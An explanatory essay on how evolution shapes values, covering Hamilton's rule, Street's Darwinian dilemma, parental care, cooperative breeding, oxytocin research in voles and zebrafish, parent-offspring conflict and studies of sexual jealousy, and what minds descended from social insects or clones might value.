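# What minds descended from hive insects, clonal organisms or other non-mammals might value

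## How natural selection shapes what an animal cares about

Humans are the only species known to argue about right and wrong, and they are mammals that bear few young, nurse them, and compete for standing in groups. Biologists, philosophers and writers on extraterrestrial life have asked how much of human morality comes from that descent, and what a reasoning species would care about if its ancestors had been bees, termites, clones, birds, fish or octopuses. Nobody has such a species to study, so the evidence comes from thought experiments and living animals. A main question is whether such a mind would have *concern for individual welfare*, which means caring how a particular individual's life goes for that individual's sake, not for its use to a group.

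When a child dies, the parents grieve for that child, and the birth of another does not cancel the loss. In a honeybee colony, according to *Do Termites Avoid Carcasses?*, 1–2% of the bees work as undertakers, who drag dead nestmates to the exit and fly off to drop them 10 to 100 metres away. *Managing the risks and rewards of death in eusocial insects* (Sun, Haynes and Zhou, 2018) explains such behaviour as a way to protect the colony's health, because a corpse can spread disease through a crowded nest of close relatives. Workers die so often that the paper compares the losses to the turnover of cells in a body. If a worker bee has any view of a dead sister, it may be only that the body should be removed from the nest.

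### Inherited tendencies and considered judgements

The philosopher Sharon Street (2006) explains in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* that natural selection cannot act directly on a moral opinion, because selection needs differences that pass from parent to offspring through genes. When people disagree about whether one ought to repay a favour, most of the disagreement probably comes from culture and upbringing. Genes can transmit a simpler *evaluative tendency*, an inherited, unreflective pull to treat something as called for. Street's examples are a bird that feels pulled to feed its chicks and a chimpanzee that experiences a threat to its infant as calling for protection. A *reflective judgement* is a considered view about what is good or right, which its holder can question and revise. The capacity for such judgements developed late and built on these much older tendencies.

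Natural selection shapes judgement indirectly, through inherited feelings. Ancestors who felt drawn to feed their offspring left more descendants than those who felt drawn to attack them. By the time some of those descendants acquired language, looking after one's children already felt right, and most people who thought about it judged that it was right.

Street's first piece of evidence is a list of six judgements that people hold widely across times and cultures, among them that we owe more to our own children than to strangers and that good treatment is a reason for good treatment in return. She then reverses each one. We can easily imagine a morality that puts strangers' children first and repays kindness with injury, but we don't find people living by it. This evidence alone is weaker than it looks, because a society that taught the reversed list might also collapse for cultural reasons.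 Her second piece of evidence, a comparison with chimpanzees, is stronger. Chimpanzees seem inclined to help those who have groomed them, shared food with them or backed them in the hierarchy, and they have no moral teaching to explain it. Street herself calls the evolutionary details speculative.

Street's main claim is that if our basic tendencies had been very different, our reflective judgements would have been very different too, "in loosely corresponding ways". She illustrates it by imagining humans who had evolved more like lions, bonobos or social insects. The correspondence is loose because, in her view, selection probably made humans flexible above all, able to adjust their values to their conditions, with strong predispositions only on core matters such as survival, offspring and reciprocity. People can also notice a tendency in themselves and decide to fight it.

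But on Street's account, people who reflect on a value judgement can only test it against their other value judgements, together with the facts. A person who rejects favouritism toward their own group does so because they value something else, such as fairness. A species with a different evolutionary inheritance would start from different values, so thinking harder would not by itself lead it to human conclusions.

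Street also argues that no truths about value hold independently of what valuing creatures care about. Philosophers dispute this. Skarsaune's *Darwin and moral realism* argues that believers in independent moral truths can adequately answer Street whether a certain normative claim is true or false. Someone who believes that such truths exist and that reasoning leads toward them has grounds to expect intelligent species to converge in their values, whatever their ancestors were. Street's account gives no reason to expect this convergence.

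### Hamilton's rule

Which tendencies toward others should selection produce? An animal that spends its own chances of breeding on another's seems bound to lose out to one that does not. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton showed when it doesn't. Under *Hamilton's rule*, selection favours helping a relative when

rb > c

where b is the relative's gain and c the helper's cost, both in expected offspring, and r is their *relatedness*: the chance, above the population average, that the two share a gene through common descent. The helper has fewer young, but the relative has more, and some of those carry the same gene for helping.

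Relatedness (r) counts only genetic similarity above the population average, because a gene spreads only if its carriers do better than the rest of the population. This answers the common objection that members of a species ought to be kind to everyone because they share nearly all their genes. *The evolution of extraordinary self-sacrifice* gives the formula as r = (Q − q)/(1 − q), where Q is the chance that helper and recipient carry identical copies of the gene and q is the same chance for two random members of the population. So r is 0 for two strangers, whose Q equals q, and 1 for clones, whose Q is 1. In ordinary sexual species, r is 1/2 between parent and child, 1/2 between full siblings and 1/8 between first cousins, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism*.

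The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane had described an example in 1955, which the philosopher Jonathan Birch quotes in *Relatedness and altruism*. Suppose a gene makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, at a one-in-ten risk of drowning. Suppose also that rescuer and child would each lose the same number of future offspring by drowning, and call that number 1. Then b = 1 and c = 0.1. If the child is the rescuer's own, rb = 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, which is five times c, and the gene spreads. If the child is a first cousin, rb = 0.125, which is just above c, and the gene still spreads. For a cousin's child, rb = 0.0625, and the gene declines. The last column of the table shows the case where the rescuer is certain to die.

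| Person saved | r | Gain divided by cost (one-in-ten risk) | Lives that balance a certain death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Child or full sibling | 1/2 | 5 | 2 |
| Grandchild, nephew or niece | 1/4 | 2.5 | 4 |
| First cousin | 1/8 | 1.25 | 8 |
| First cousin's child | 1/16 | 0.625 | 16 |

Nobody works through Hamilton's rule before rescuing someone from drowning. Haldane, who had twice pulled possibly drowning people out of the water, remarked that he'd had no time for such calculations. Animals need not even recognise their kin. A bird that feeds whatever gapes in its nest will usually feed its own chicks, which is enough for selection to favour the habit, even though cuckoos exploit it. Selection thus ties helping to a cue, sometimes an odd one. Birch describes a gene in the fire ant *Solenopsis invicta* that gives queens a distinctive smell and leads workers with the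 same gene to spare those queens and decapitate others. So although Hamilton's rule predicts whom an animal will tend to help, the animal itself may care about a smell or a place, if it cares about anything.

Relatedness is only one of the three terms in Hamilton's rule. In long-tailed tits, some adults help to feed another pair's brood, and *Helping in cooperatively breeding long-tailed tits* applies the rule to them using measured values. Helping lowers a helper's survival rate by 0.23, a loss of 0.0287 in offspring weighted by relatedness. The average brood has 8.9 chicks, 53% of them male, and a helper raises each chick's chance of joining the adult population by 0.062. The relatedness between helper and brood is only 0.16, so the gain through male chicks is 8.9 × 0.53 × 0.062 × 0.16, or about 0.047. This gain exceeds the loss, even though the birds are rather distant relatives, because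 helping improves the chicks' chances so much.

Biologists still argue over how much the rule explains. Martin Nowak, Corina Tarnita and Edward O. Wilson attacked it in 2010, and more than a hundred researchers signed a rebuttal. Birch defends a very general version in which r, b and c are averages over a whole population. *The inclusive fitness controversy* allows for "legitimate debate" over what such an abstract result explains. Birch also grants that this version describes only what selection favours now, and that all three quantities may shift as the population changes. We therefore can't infer the values of a distant descendant from the relatedness of animals alive today.

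Three ways of life change the terms of the rule sharply.

- *Eusocial* animals live in colonies with overlapping generations and shared care of young, where most members do not breed. A sterile worker has no offspring of her own to lose, so c is close to zero for almost anything she does. In bees, ants and wasps an unusual system of inheritance, haplodiploidy, alters r as well.
- *Clonal* groups consist of genetically identical individuals that arise without sex. With r at 1, selection favours any sacrifice that gives another member more than it costs.
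- *Semelparous* animals breed once and then die. After breeding they have no later offspring to protect, so a parent can spend everything on its one brood. If it dies before the young hatch, though, it never meets them, and selection has no parental care to work on.

### From a living animal to a hypothetical mind

Inferring an imagined species' values from these facts takes three steps: from behaviour to motive, from motive to reflective judgement, and from a living lineage to an intelligent descendant. Any one of these steps can fail even if the other two are sound.

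Ants show how inferring motives from behaviour can go wrong. Workers of many species carry their dead to refuse piles, which early naturalists described as cemeteries. In *Chemical Releasers*, Wilson, Durlach and Roth (1958) soaked three worker corpses in acetone for one to three weeks, dried them and returned them to the colony. The ants licked and chewed these corpses instead of taking them to the refuse pile, but carried off untreated corpses lying alongside. The main trigger was oleic acid, a product of decay. When the experimenters dabbed a little on healthy workers, nestmates carried them to the refuse pile too. The ants were responding to a chemical, and this behaviour doesn't require an idea of death, let alone respect for the dead.

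The same caution applies to sacrifice. Workers of the Brazilian ant *Forelius pusillus* close the nest from the outside at night, which hides it from predators but leaves the workers to die, as Sun and colleagues recount. This is altruism in the biological sense, which concerns only effects on reproduction, whereas psychological altruism requires an intention to help. The philosopher Elliott Sober has argued that either kind can occur without the other. He has also argued that selection could well produce the psychological kind, since parents who really care about their children may raise more of them than parents who only act as if they care. So it would be equally hasty to conclude that an animal feels nothing just because its behaviour spreads its genes.

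Even if the motive is real, reflective judgement may go against it. Many people who notice that they are inclined to favour their own group conclude that membership of another group is no reason to treat anyone worse. Street uses this example and explains it by the other values such people hold. Adoption is a plainer example, since adoptive parents devote years to a child who is usually unrelated to them. How often reflection overrides such motives is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* contrasts the view that people reach moral judgements through autonomous reflection with the challenge that emotion causes the judgement and reasoning justifies it afterwards. If the challenge is right, a philosopher descended from bees would mostly find arguments for what bees already do. Her conclusions would be much harder to predict if people do reason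 their way to new values.

The step from a living lineage to its descendants is the hardest to check, though one case has a known answer. Bonobos are among our closest relatives, and they have sex with all kinds of partners and in all kinds of circumstances. A prediction of human sexual morality based on bonobos would have been badly wrong, even though the evolutionary distance is far shorter than the one between a honeybee and anything that could hold a conversation. Becoming intelligent may itself change what selection favours. Insect workers are easy to replace partly because they live short lives and learn little. A worker who needed years of teaching would be harder to replace, so selection might favour nursing her when she was hurt. That is a guess, but forecasts that simply add intelligence to a modern bee also depend on a guess, that selection would keep favouring the same behaviour.

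### Why anyone wants to know

Biologists and philosophers mostly use imagined species to test how contingent morality is. Darwin did so in 1871 with a remark about people reared like hive-bees, and Street does so to argue about the nature of value. The species need not exist for this purpose, as long as a different ancestry would have produced different convictions held with the same confidence.

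Writers on the long-term future want to forecast what aliens will value. Buhler, in *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value*, expects most of what matters in the future to depend on civilisations that develop artificial general intelligence and settle other stars, and cites estimates that an expanding humanity would eventually meet others doing the same. Their values would then affect whether the two sides cooperate or fight, whether a region of space is better off with humans in it than with aliens, and which goods humans should concentrate on because the aliens will neglect them. The second question affects how much weight to give now to preventing human extinction. One reader replied that a future superintelligence would infer alien values far better than we can. That is a fair point about the eventual meeting, but it does not help with choices people face before such a system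 exists.

The forum essay *Alien Axiology* argues that ancestry will hardly matter, because species become more cooperative as they grow more intelligent and spread into more environments, and because a species that exploits weaker neighbours invites stronger ones to treat it the same way. It concludes that surviving civilisations will converge on restraint. Some of the biology is shaky. The essay describes worker policing in insects as the killing of colony members that have become too genetically distinct, but workers actually destroy eggs laid by other workers or attack the layers. The strategic argument also requires a stronger party that is watching and willing to punish. Even if it succeeds, it concerns only how civilisations treat one another, and two civilisations could keep a treaty without either caring about its own individual members.

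## Human values that may come from mammalian parenting

Most people believe that the weak deserve protection, that a child's death is one of the worst things that can happen, and that parents may put their own children first. Biologists since Darwin have traced these beliefs to the way mammals raise their young.

A newborn mammal cannot feed itself and depends on milk from its mother, who can nurse only a few young at once. An animal that sheds thousands of eggs loses very little when one hatchling dies, but a woman who loses one of the five children she has raised loses a fifth of her offspring and years of work. The difference lies in how much the young gain from care, the b of Hamilton's rule, since relatedness between parent and child is the same in cod as in humans. A nursing infant dies without care, so selection favours mothers who find its cry hard to ignore and who stay attached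 to that particular infant.

Human parents, like nesting birds, respond to cues. In 1943 the ethologist Konrad Lorenz listed some that work on humans, including a large head, big eyes and round cheeks. People also coo over puppies, which have the same features. Selection favours a response that errs toward caring, because a parent loses little by sometimes comforting the wrong creature but may lose their own infant by overlooking it. People who reflect on their urge to care for other helpless beings may conclude that the weak in general deserve protection.

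In *The Origins of Altruism in Offspring Care* (2013), the psychologist Stephanie Preston compares people who rush to save a stranger with mother rats that retrieve pups from outside the nest. A female rat that has never given birth tends to avoid pups at first, but begins to retrieve them after repeated exposure. Preston therefore describes avoidance and approach as competing responses, and says that the hormones of birth or familiarity with pups can make approach prevail. Her account predicts that people will help most readily when a victim is vulnerable, visibly distressed and in immediate need of something the bystander knows how to do. A toddler who has fallen into a pond meets all these conditions, while a famine abroad meets few of them, though far more lives are at stake. Human generosity seems to follow this pattern, but that is only modest evidence that it originated in parental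 care, because an animal that had evolved to help its friends in return for help would also do best to respond to urgent needs that it could meet.

### Darwin on parental affection

In 1869 Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at the idea of natural selection independently of Darwin, said that it could not have produced humanity's moral nature, which he credited to a "Higher Intelligence". *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics* (Hale, 2021) describes Darwin's account of morality as a reply to Wallace. Darwin also wanted to show that most of the philosophers he had read were wrong to suppose that morality began in self-interest.

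In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin writes that the pleasure animals take in company is "probably an extension of the parental or filial affections", because social instincts seem to develop where the young stay with their parents for a long time. Animals that enjoy their family's company come to enjoy the company of a group, feel some sympathy for its members and help them. If such animals became intelligent, they would remember times when they had acted on a passing appetite, such as hunger, instead of this more lasting attachment, and the memory would make them uncomfortable. Darwin takes this discomfort to be the beginning of conscience. Language would then let the group tell each member how to behave, and habit would strengthen obedience.

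Darwin separates sympathy from love. He remarks that a mother may passionately love her sleeping baby but can hardly feel sympathy for it then. Adam Smith had argued that sympathy comes from memory. The sight of a hungry person revives our own memories of hunger, and we relieve the other person's pain to be rid of ours. Darwin objects that a stranger's hunger should revive those memories as well as a friend's does, but we sympathise far more with people we love. He concludes that affection determines whom an animal sympathises with, and supposes that lions and tigers sympathise with their own young and no other animal. His account has the advantage of tracing partiality and compassion to one cause, since most people hold both values and find that they conflict.

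Darwin's evidence is mostly anecdotal, and some of it counts against his view. He retells a traveller's story of a large male baboon that went back past a pack of dogs to fetch a six-month-old left behind. But he also reports that herds expel wounded animals or gore them to death, so helplessness does not reliably bring out care even in social mammals. Darwin had trouble explaining how self-sacrifice survives when the bravest die first. As Hale recounts, he suggested that kinship, praise and women's preference for brave husbands might offset these deaths, and he believed that habits could become hereditary, which biologists now reject in the form he had in mind.

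Darwin also attributes parental affection, "or some feeling which replaces it", to starfish, spiders and earwigs. If he is right, parenting is not unique to mammals, and it does not lead to society or morality by itself. His argument requires the young to stay with their parents long enough for affection to spread beyond the parent.

### Shared child-rearing

The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy thinks humans became different from other apes because more people looked after each child. Among other living apes, the mother does nearly all the caring. Among humans, fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of a child's care after early infancy, according to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*. Biologists call such arrangements *cooperative breeding*, and care by animals other than the parents *alloparental care*. Hrdy argues that while an infant chimpanzee can take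 its mother's attention for granted, a human infant with several possible carers did better if it could read their moods and win them over, and its mother did better if she could judge who would help. The helpers also needed some motive to help, even if that motive evolved because the child was a relative or because the group punished those who didn't help.

Hrdy's theory is about an unusual kind of mammal. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* estimates that helpers other than the parents provide for young in 9% of 10,000 bird species but in perhaps 3% of 4,500 mammal species. In more than 30% of primate species, individuals other than the mother care for young and give them at least a little food. But the only primates whose young get a lot of food from others, in addition to what their parents provide, are humans and one family of South American monkeys, the marmosets and tamarins.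 Humans are far more closely related to chimpanzees than to marmosets, so if Hrdy is right, similar pressures produced similar feelings in two separate lineages.

Marmosets in captive groups may share up to 80% of the items they obtain in food-sharing tests, according to *Marmoset prosociality is intentional*. An adult will often hold out a piece of food, call the young and wait for them to come and take it.

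Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, tested the theory by giving the same kind of task to 24 groups from 15 primate species, including humans. Any member of a group could deliver food to the others but got none for itself. Across species, the best predictor by far of this unprompted giving was extensive allomaternal care, meaning care by anyone except the mother, including the father. Humans fitted the same pattern as the other primates, so Burkart and colleagues concluded that shared child-rearing was the simplest explanation of human cooperation.

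The researchers had only one group for 11 of the 15 species, according to *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014*, the description of a dataset for reanalysis, so one unusually generous group could have set the score for its species. A more serious problem is that all the cooperative breeders apart from humans belonged to the marmoset family, as *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid* points out. The comparison therefore contains only two lineages that evolved cooperative breeding, and anything else that marmosets share with humans could explain the result.

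Other animals provide a better test, and so far the results are mixed. Azure-winged magpies breed cooperatively and give food to others without prompting. But *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists rats and African grey parrots among the species that showed helpful tendencies in experiments, and cotton-top tamarins and meerkats, both cooperative breeders, among those that didn't. The paper also links giving in the crow family to both colonial nesting and shared care of young, so tolerating close neighbours may matter as much as looking after their chicks.

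*Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025) examines whether large brains, helpless infants, shared care or cooperation came first. Upright walking is an unlikely trigger, because human ancestors walked upright long before their newborns became as undeveloped as ours. The paper favours shared care as an early trigger, but notes that these traits probably reinforced one another, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. Other researchers put more weight on culture, which lets people cooperate in large groups of non-relatives. If they are right, a talking species might become cooperative without ever having shared the care of its young.

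### Bonding without the oxytocin receptor

If attachment depended on chemistry found only in mammals, other lineages would be unlikely to develop it. Oxytocin, the hormone that makes milk flow when an infant suckles, seemed a good candidate for such chemistry. Much of the evidence comes from prairie voles, rodents whose mates form lasting bonds and raise pups together. Many researchers suspect that these bonds reuse the older mechanisms that bond mother and infant.

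*The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis*, a 2026 review, describes earlier experiments that appeared to show that oxytocin controls bonding in voles. Infusing oxytocin into the brains of females made them prefer a partner to a stranger, and blocking it with a drug prevented the preference. Females with extra oxytocin receptors in the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, also took more care of unfamiliar pups.

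In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles* (2023), Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues used gene editing to breed three lines of voles with no working oxytocin receptor. Each vole lived with a normal mate for a week. The researchers then tethered the mate at one end of an enclosure and a stranger of the opposite sex at the other, and left the vole free to move between them for three hours. Males and females of all three lines spent more time huddling with their mates than with the strangers, as normal voles do.

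The voles without the receptor also cared for their young. In four 20-minute observations soon after the birth, they spent as much time with their pups as normal parents did. Mouse mothers without the receptor lose every pup within a day because their milk never flows, but the vole mothers weaned some of theirs, although the surviving litters were smaller and the pups lighter. All six mothers that dropped out of the observations because they or their mates had died lacked the receptor, so losing it did harm.

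Berendzen and colleagues offer two explanations for the conflict with the earlier work. The drugs may have acted on something besides the oxytocin receptor, or voles that lack the receptor from conception may develop a substitute, perhaps through the related hormone vasopressin. Some of the same researchers have since found that the substitute is imperfect. *Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding* (Long, Hoglen and colleagues, 2026) reports that females without the receptor preferred their partners after only six hours together, just as normal females did. After five days, all ten normal males also preferred their partners, but of nine males without the receptor, five preferred the partner and three strongly preferred the stranger. Three animals are weak evidence, but they suggest that oxytocin makes bonding more reliable and is not essential to it.

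So attachment does not depend entirely on one receptor, even in the species whose study made oxytocin well known. A lineage with different hormones might well evolve lasting bonds if its young needed them.

### Spreading fear in zebrafish

Some of what looks like mammalian sympathy may be older than mammals. The ancestors of zebrafish and mammals separated more than 400 million years ago, and zebrafish scatter their eggs and leave them. If zebrafish respond to one another's distress, that response can hardly have come from nursing.

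An injured zebrafish releases a substance from its skin, and others that smell it dart about and then freeze. In *Evolutionarily conserved role of oxytocin in social fear contagion in zebrafish* (2023), Akinrinade, Kareklas and colleagues put this substance into a shoal's tank while another fish watched from a neighbouring tank, where it could see the shoal but not smell the substance. Normal observers froze more when the shoal was in distress, but fish that lacked oxytocin or one of its two receptors did not. When the researchers injected oxytocin into fish that could not make it, they began to freeze like the normal observers.

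To check whether the observers were merely copying movements, the researchers showed each fish two videos of the same zebrafish, one swimming calmly and one repeatedly showing alarm, and then replaced both with calm footage. Normal observers moved toward the side where the fish had been in distress, although there was no longer any alarm to copy. Those without working oxytocin signalling preferred the other side. Akinrinade and colleagues interpret the approach as recognition of another's emotional state. They suggest that it may even help the frightened fish, since company calms zebrafish, but say that this needs more evidence. An observer might approach because a fish that has just noticed danger is worth watching.

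The biologist Hans Hofmann told the Associated Press (2023) that oxytocin is more like "a thermostat that determines what is socially salient in a particular situation" than a love hormone. If he is right, the same hormone can make a fish attend to a frightened neighbour and a vole attend to its pup, so we can infer little about what an animal cares for from the fact that it has oxytocin.

These results count against deriving all sympathy from parental affection. Zebrafish have no family life, yet they react more strongly to the distress of familiar fish, a partiality that Darwin explained by love. A fish that catches its neighbour's fear escapes the predator sooner, but contagious fear gives an animal no reason to stay with a wounded companion. Parenting plausibly added the desire to end another's trouble and the willingness to sacrifice something to do so. The parenting need not have been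 mammalian, since many birds and some fish also guard and feed their young.

### Infanticide and concern for strangers

Many societies have approved of killing babies, so parental feeling does not fix what people judge to be right. When a critic suggested to Darwin that greater intelligence would soften an animal's customs, he replied that many human societies limited their numbers by killing infant girls. His reports were second-hand and reflected Victorian prejudices, but the practice was also common in societies that left their own records. Aristotle, who thought carefully about ethics, recommended in the *Politics* a law against rearing deformed children.

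Infanticide is less of an exception because parents who killed or abandoned an infant usually did so soon after the birth, before much attachment had formed. In ancient Athens, a family accepted a newborn at a ceremony some days after the birth, and exposed an unwanted one before then. People who practised infanticide could still grieve bitterly for an older child. Parents seem to become attached to a child once they have begun to raise it, while their views of newborns before that point vary with custom and circumstance.

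Hrdy also sees infanticide as a consequence of shared child-rearing. A mother who cannot raise a child alone has to judge whether she will have help, and Hrdy argues that human mothers are more willing than other ape mothers to give up an infant when they expect none. If so, shared child-rearing made humans attentive to other people's children but also made mothers' commitment to their own more conditional. An intelligent species whose mothers raised their young alone might find it unthinkable for a mother to abandon her baby and feel little for other mothers' babies, though no such species exists to test this.

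Some people have also concluded, on reflection, that parents should not favour their own children. Plato proposed in the *Republic* that the guardians of his ideal city should raise children in common, with no parent knowing which child was theirs. In the twentieth century many Israeli kibbutzim, which were collective farming communities, had children sleep in communal houses instead of with their parents, partly out of egalitarian conviction. The practice lasted for decades but proved hard to sustain, and nearly all of these kibbutzim eventually moved the children back to their parents' homes. Pressure from parents and wider changes in kibbutz life both contributed.

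Concern for strangers is the more successful departure from values rooted in parenting. On his travels, Darwin had met people who were considerate to their companions and indifferent to the worst suffering of outsiders. He thought that if morality came from reason alone, people would have shown the same regard to everyone from the start. He believed instead that affection came first and reason widened it. As small tribes joined into larger communities, people would need only "the simplest reason" to see that they should extend their sympathies to fellow citizens they had never met. After that, only an "artificial barrier" would keep those sympathies from reaching the people of all nations. He believed sympathy for animals was among the latest additions.

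Reasoning of this kind has to start from values people already hold, as Street's account implies. A parent who sits up with a sick child wants that child to stop hurting. Once people care about one individual in this way, they can notice that a stranger's child hurts just as much and ask why that should matter less. The argument gives them grounds to extend their concern for individual welfare, but only if they already have some. An intelligent species that had never raised its young might first develop such concern through friendship or a bond between mates. If its members had no attachments to particular individuals at all, pointing out that strangers suffer too would give them no reason to help.

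## Human values that may come from sexual reproduction and primate rank

Husbands and wives are seldom close relatives, so their relatedness is near 0. Under Hamilton's rule, selection therefore gives neither much inclination to sacrifice for the other until they have a child. From then on, each gains when the other keeps the child alive. Their interests still differ because either could have children with someone else, and the child's interests differ from those of both parents. Much of human morality is about people like these, who need one another but have partly different interests.

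Sexual reproduction creates these differences by mixing genes. A person has 23 pairs of chromosomes, the long molecules that carry genes, and each egg or sperm contains one chromosome from each pair, drawn at random. One parent can therefore produce 2²³, or about 8.4 million, combinations, and a couple about 70 trillion, without counting the pieces that paired chromosomes swap. Siblings other than identical twins are unlikely to have the same genes. A child gets half its genes from each parent, so r between parent and child is 1/2. Between full siblings, the random draw makes r 1/2 on average.

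A child seems to be irreplaceable because of its parents' attachment to it, which does not depend on the child having unique genes. Parents of identical twins do not think of one as a spare for the other, which counts against the idea that the belief in every person's irreplaceability comes from this genetic uniqueness.

### Conflict between parents and children

In 1974 the biologist Robert Trivers worked out the consequences of a child being only half related to its mother. Consider a mother who is nursing one child and could stop to have another. Suppose each further month of nursing reduces the expected offspring of the next child, a full sibling, by 0.4. The nursing child's gain from each month shrinks as it grows and learns to eat other food. The mother is equally related to both children, so selection favours her nursing only while this gain is larger than the sibling's loss. The nursing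 child is related to itself by 1 and to its sibling by 1/2, so selection favours it demanding milk until its gain falls below half the sibling's loss. The table uses invented gains for three ages.

| Nursing child | Its gain from another month | Balance for the mother's genes | Balance for the child's genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | 0.8 | 0.40 − 0.20 = +0.20 | 0.80 − 0.20 = +0.60 |
| Toddler | 0.3 | 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 | 0.30 − 0.20 = +0.10 |
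| Older child | 0.1 | 0.05 − 0.20 = −0.15 | 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10 |

Mother and child agree that a newborn should be nursed and an older child should not, but they disagree about the toddler, and weaning is indeed a time of tantrums. If the next baby has a different father, the toddler's relatedness to it is only 1/4, and selection favours resisting weaning for longer.

Such conflicts arise wherever parents and offspring are not genetically identical, as Crespi and Semeniuk (2004) point out, so a mother and her clone would not have them. Trivers expected the conflict to begin in the womb, where the offspring can use only chemical tactics. After birth, the child is too small to take milk by force and has to use psychological tactics. A child that cries as if it were starving may get more than one that cries only as much as it needs to, and a parent may do better by discounting some of the crying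 than by always giving in.

Siblings quarrel for the same reason. Selection favours a child's helping a full sibling only when the sibling gains more than twice what the child loses, but it favours parents who encourage any help that brings more gain than loss. Suppose that by sharing food, a boy would lose 2 and his sister would gain 3. Sharing would help spread his parents' genes, but keeping the food would do more to spread his own. Parents will therefore tend to tell their children to be kinder to one another than the children are inclined to be. This may be one source of the idea that morality requires people to count others' interests equally with their own, since selection inclines parents to weigh full siblings equally. It can't be the only source, because teachers and neighbours with no genetic stake in the family also tell children to share.

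The biologist Richard Alexander argued in 1974 that parents would win these conflicts, as *parent offspring conflict and manipulation* recounts. He reasoned that a child with a gene for grabbing more than its share would grow up to have grabbing children, and so would raise fewer of them. But such a gene can gain more through the child who grabs than it loses through the siblings, only half of whom carry it. A more lasting weakness of Trivers's theory was that it gave few testable predictions. It shows where interests diverge but not who gets their way. Godfray (1995), in *Evolutionary theory of parent-offspring conflict*, reported widespread dissatisfaction with the lack of predictions and placed more hope in newer models of how the conflicts end.

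### Choosing and keeping a mate

Two years earlier, Trivers had explained why males and females of many species behave differently in courtship. His theory of *parental investment*, which Vance and Shackelford (2021) summarise in *Robert Trivers*, predicts that the sex that invests more in its offspring will be more selective about mates, and that the other sex will compete harder for them. A female mammal invests at least a pregnancy and a period of nursing, but a male may contribute only sperm. Having ten mates instead of one can greatly increase the number of young a male fathers but hardly increases the number a female bears. In some pipefish, the male carries the eggs and females compete for males, which suggests that investment matters more than being male or female.

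Human fathers often do a great deal for their children. Buss, Larsen and colleagues (1992) remark in *Sex Differences in Jealousy* that humans arguably show more paternal investment than any other of the 200 primate species. When a child needs two providers, each has reason to choose a partner carefully and to want that partner to stay. Romantic love may have evolved partly to meet this need. People in love want one particular person and mostly stop comparing that person with others, so their partner can more safely spend years raising a child with them.

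The theory predicts average differences in what men and women look for, but it doesn't oblige anyone to behave accordingly. People have drawn opposite conclusions from the same biology. According to Hale, Darwin thought that females chose their mates among animals and early humans, but was sure that men did the choosing among modern people, an opinion that fitted the conventions of his class. The American feminists Eliza Burt Gamble and Charlotte Perkins Gilman used his account of female choice as scientific support for women's rights. Gender roles probably have some root in pregnancy and nursing, which only women could do, but most of what societies then added came from custom.

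### Jealousy and fidelity

A woman who gives birth knows that the child is hers, but a man may unknowingly spend years raising another man's child. Buss and colleagues reasoned that selection would therefore make men especially sensitive to a partner having sex with someone else. Women risked losing a partner's help, and the best warning of that would be him falling in love with another woman.

In the first of three studies, 202 American undergraduates imagined that a partner had become interested in someone else, and chose whether a deep emotional attachment or passionate sex would upset them more. Sex was the choice of 60% of the men and 17% of the women. In the second study, 55 students imagined each kind of infidelity while electrodes recorded their responses. Skin conductance, a measure of arousal, rose more in men when they imagined sexual infidelity and more in women when they imagined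 emotional infidelity. Men's pulses rose by 4.8 beats a minute for sexual infidelity and 3.0 for emotional infidelity, while women's rose about equally for both. The third study gave 309 students a similar choice, and 49% of men and 19% of women chose sex. Among the men, 55% of those who had been in a committed sexual relationship chose sex, compared with 29% of those who had not. The difference between the sexes is large, but about half the men in the third study chose emotional attachment, the answer the theory predicts for women.

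Critics objected to making people choose between sexual and emotional infidelity. *Evolutionary Origins of Sex Differences in Jealousy?* attributes the result to beliefs about how often one accompanies the other. A man who thinks that women rarely have sex without love will take a girlfriend's affair as evidence of both, so he will pick sex as the worse news. A woman who thinks that men often have sex without love will be more alarmed if her boyfriend falls in love, because he is probably having sex as well. Such inferences about the partner would explain the answers without a special kind of male jealousy.

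DeSteno, Bartlett and colleagues tested the method in a paper also titled *Sex Differences in Jealousy*. The sex difference appeared only when they forced people to choose between sexual and emotional infidelity. On every other measure, both men and women reported more jealousy over sexual infidelity. In a second experiment, the difference disappeared even in the forced choice when participants were distracted. An automatic, evolved reaction ought to survive distraction better than an answer people work out.

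Later evidence partly supported the sex difference. A commentary, again titled *Sex Differences in Jealousy*, describes a meta-analysis of 199 results from 47 independent samples, which found the difference on rating scales too. This is compatible with the earlier finding, since both sexes may rate sexual infidelity as worse than emotional infidelity, with a wider gap among men. Sagarin, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *A Reproductive Threat-Based Model of Evolved Sex Differences in Jealousy*, report that the difference disappears among lesbians and gay men, and among heterosexuals who imagine their partner with someone of the partner's own sex. That fits an explanation based on pregnancy, because such affairs cannot produce a child.

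*Sex Differences in Distress From Infidelity* reports four attempts to replicate a 2004 study, with 1,952 participants in total. When the researchers pooled the results with the original data, they found a smaller sex difference among younger people than the 2004 study had, and none among older people. The 2004 study had found that the difference lasted into later life. But Buss and colleagues had predicted in 1992 that men's sexual jealousy would fade as their partners aged and became less likely to conceive.

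Buss and colleagues also cited research identifying male sexual jealousy as the leading cause of wife-beating and of murder between spouses. Harris (2003), in *A Review of Sex Differences in Sexual Jealousy*, replied that men commit most murders of every kind. After accounting for this, she found no evidence that jealousy drives men to kill more than it drives women to.

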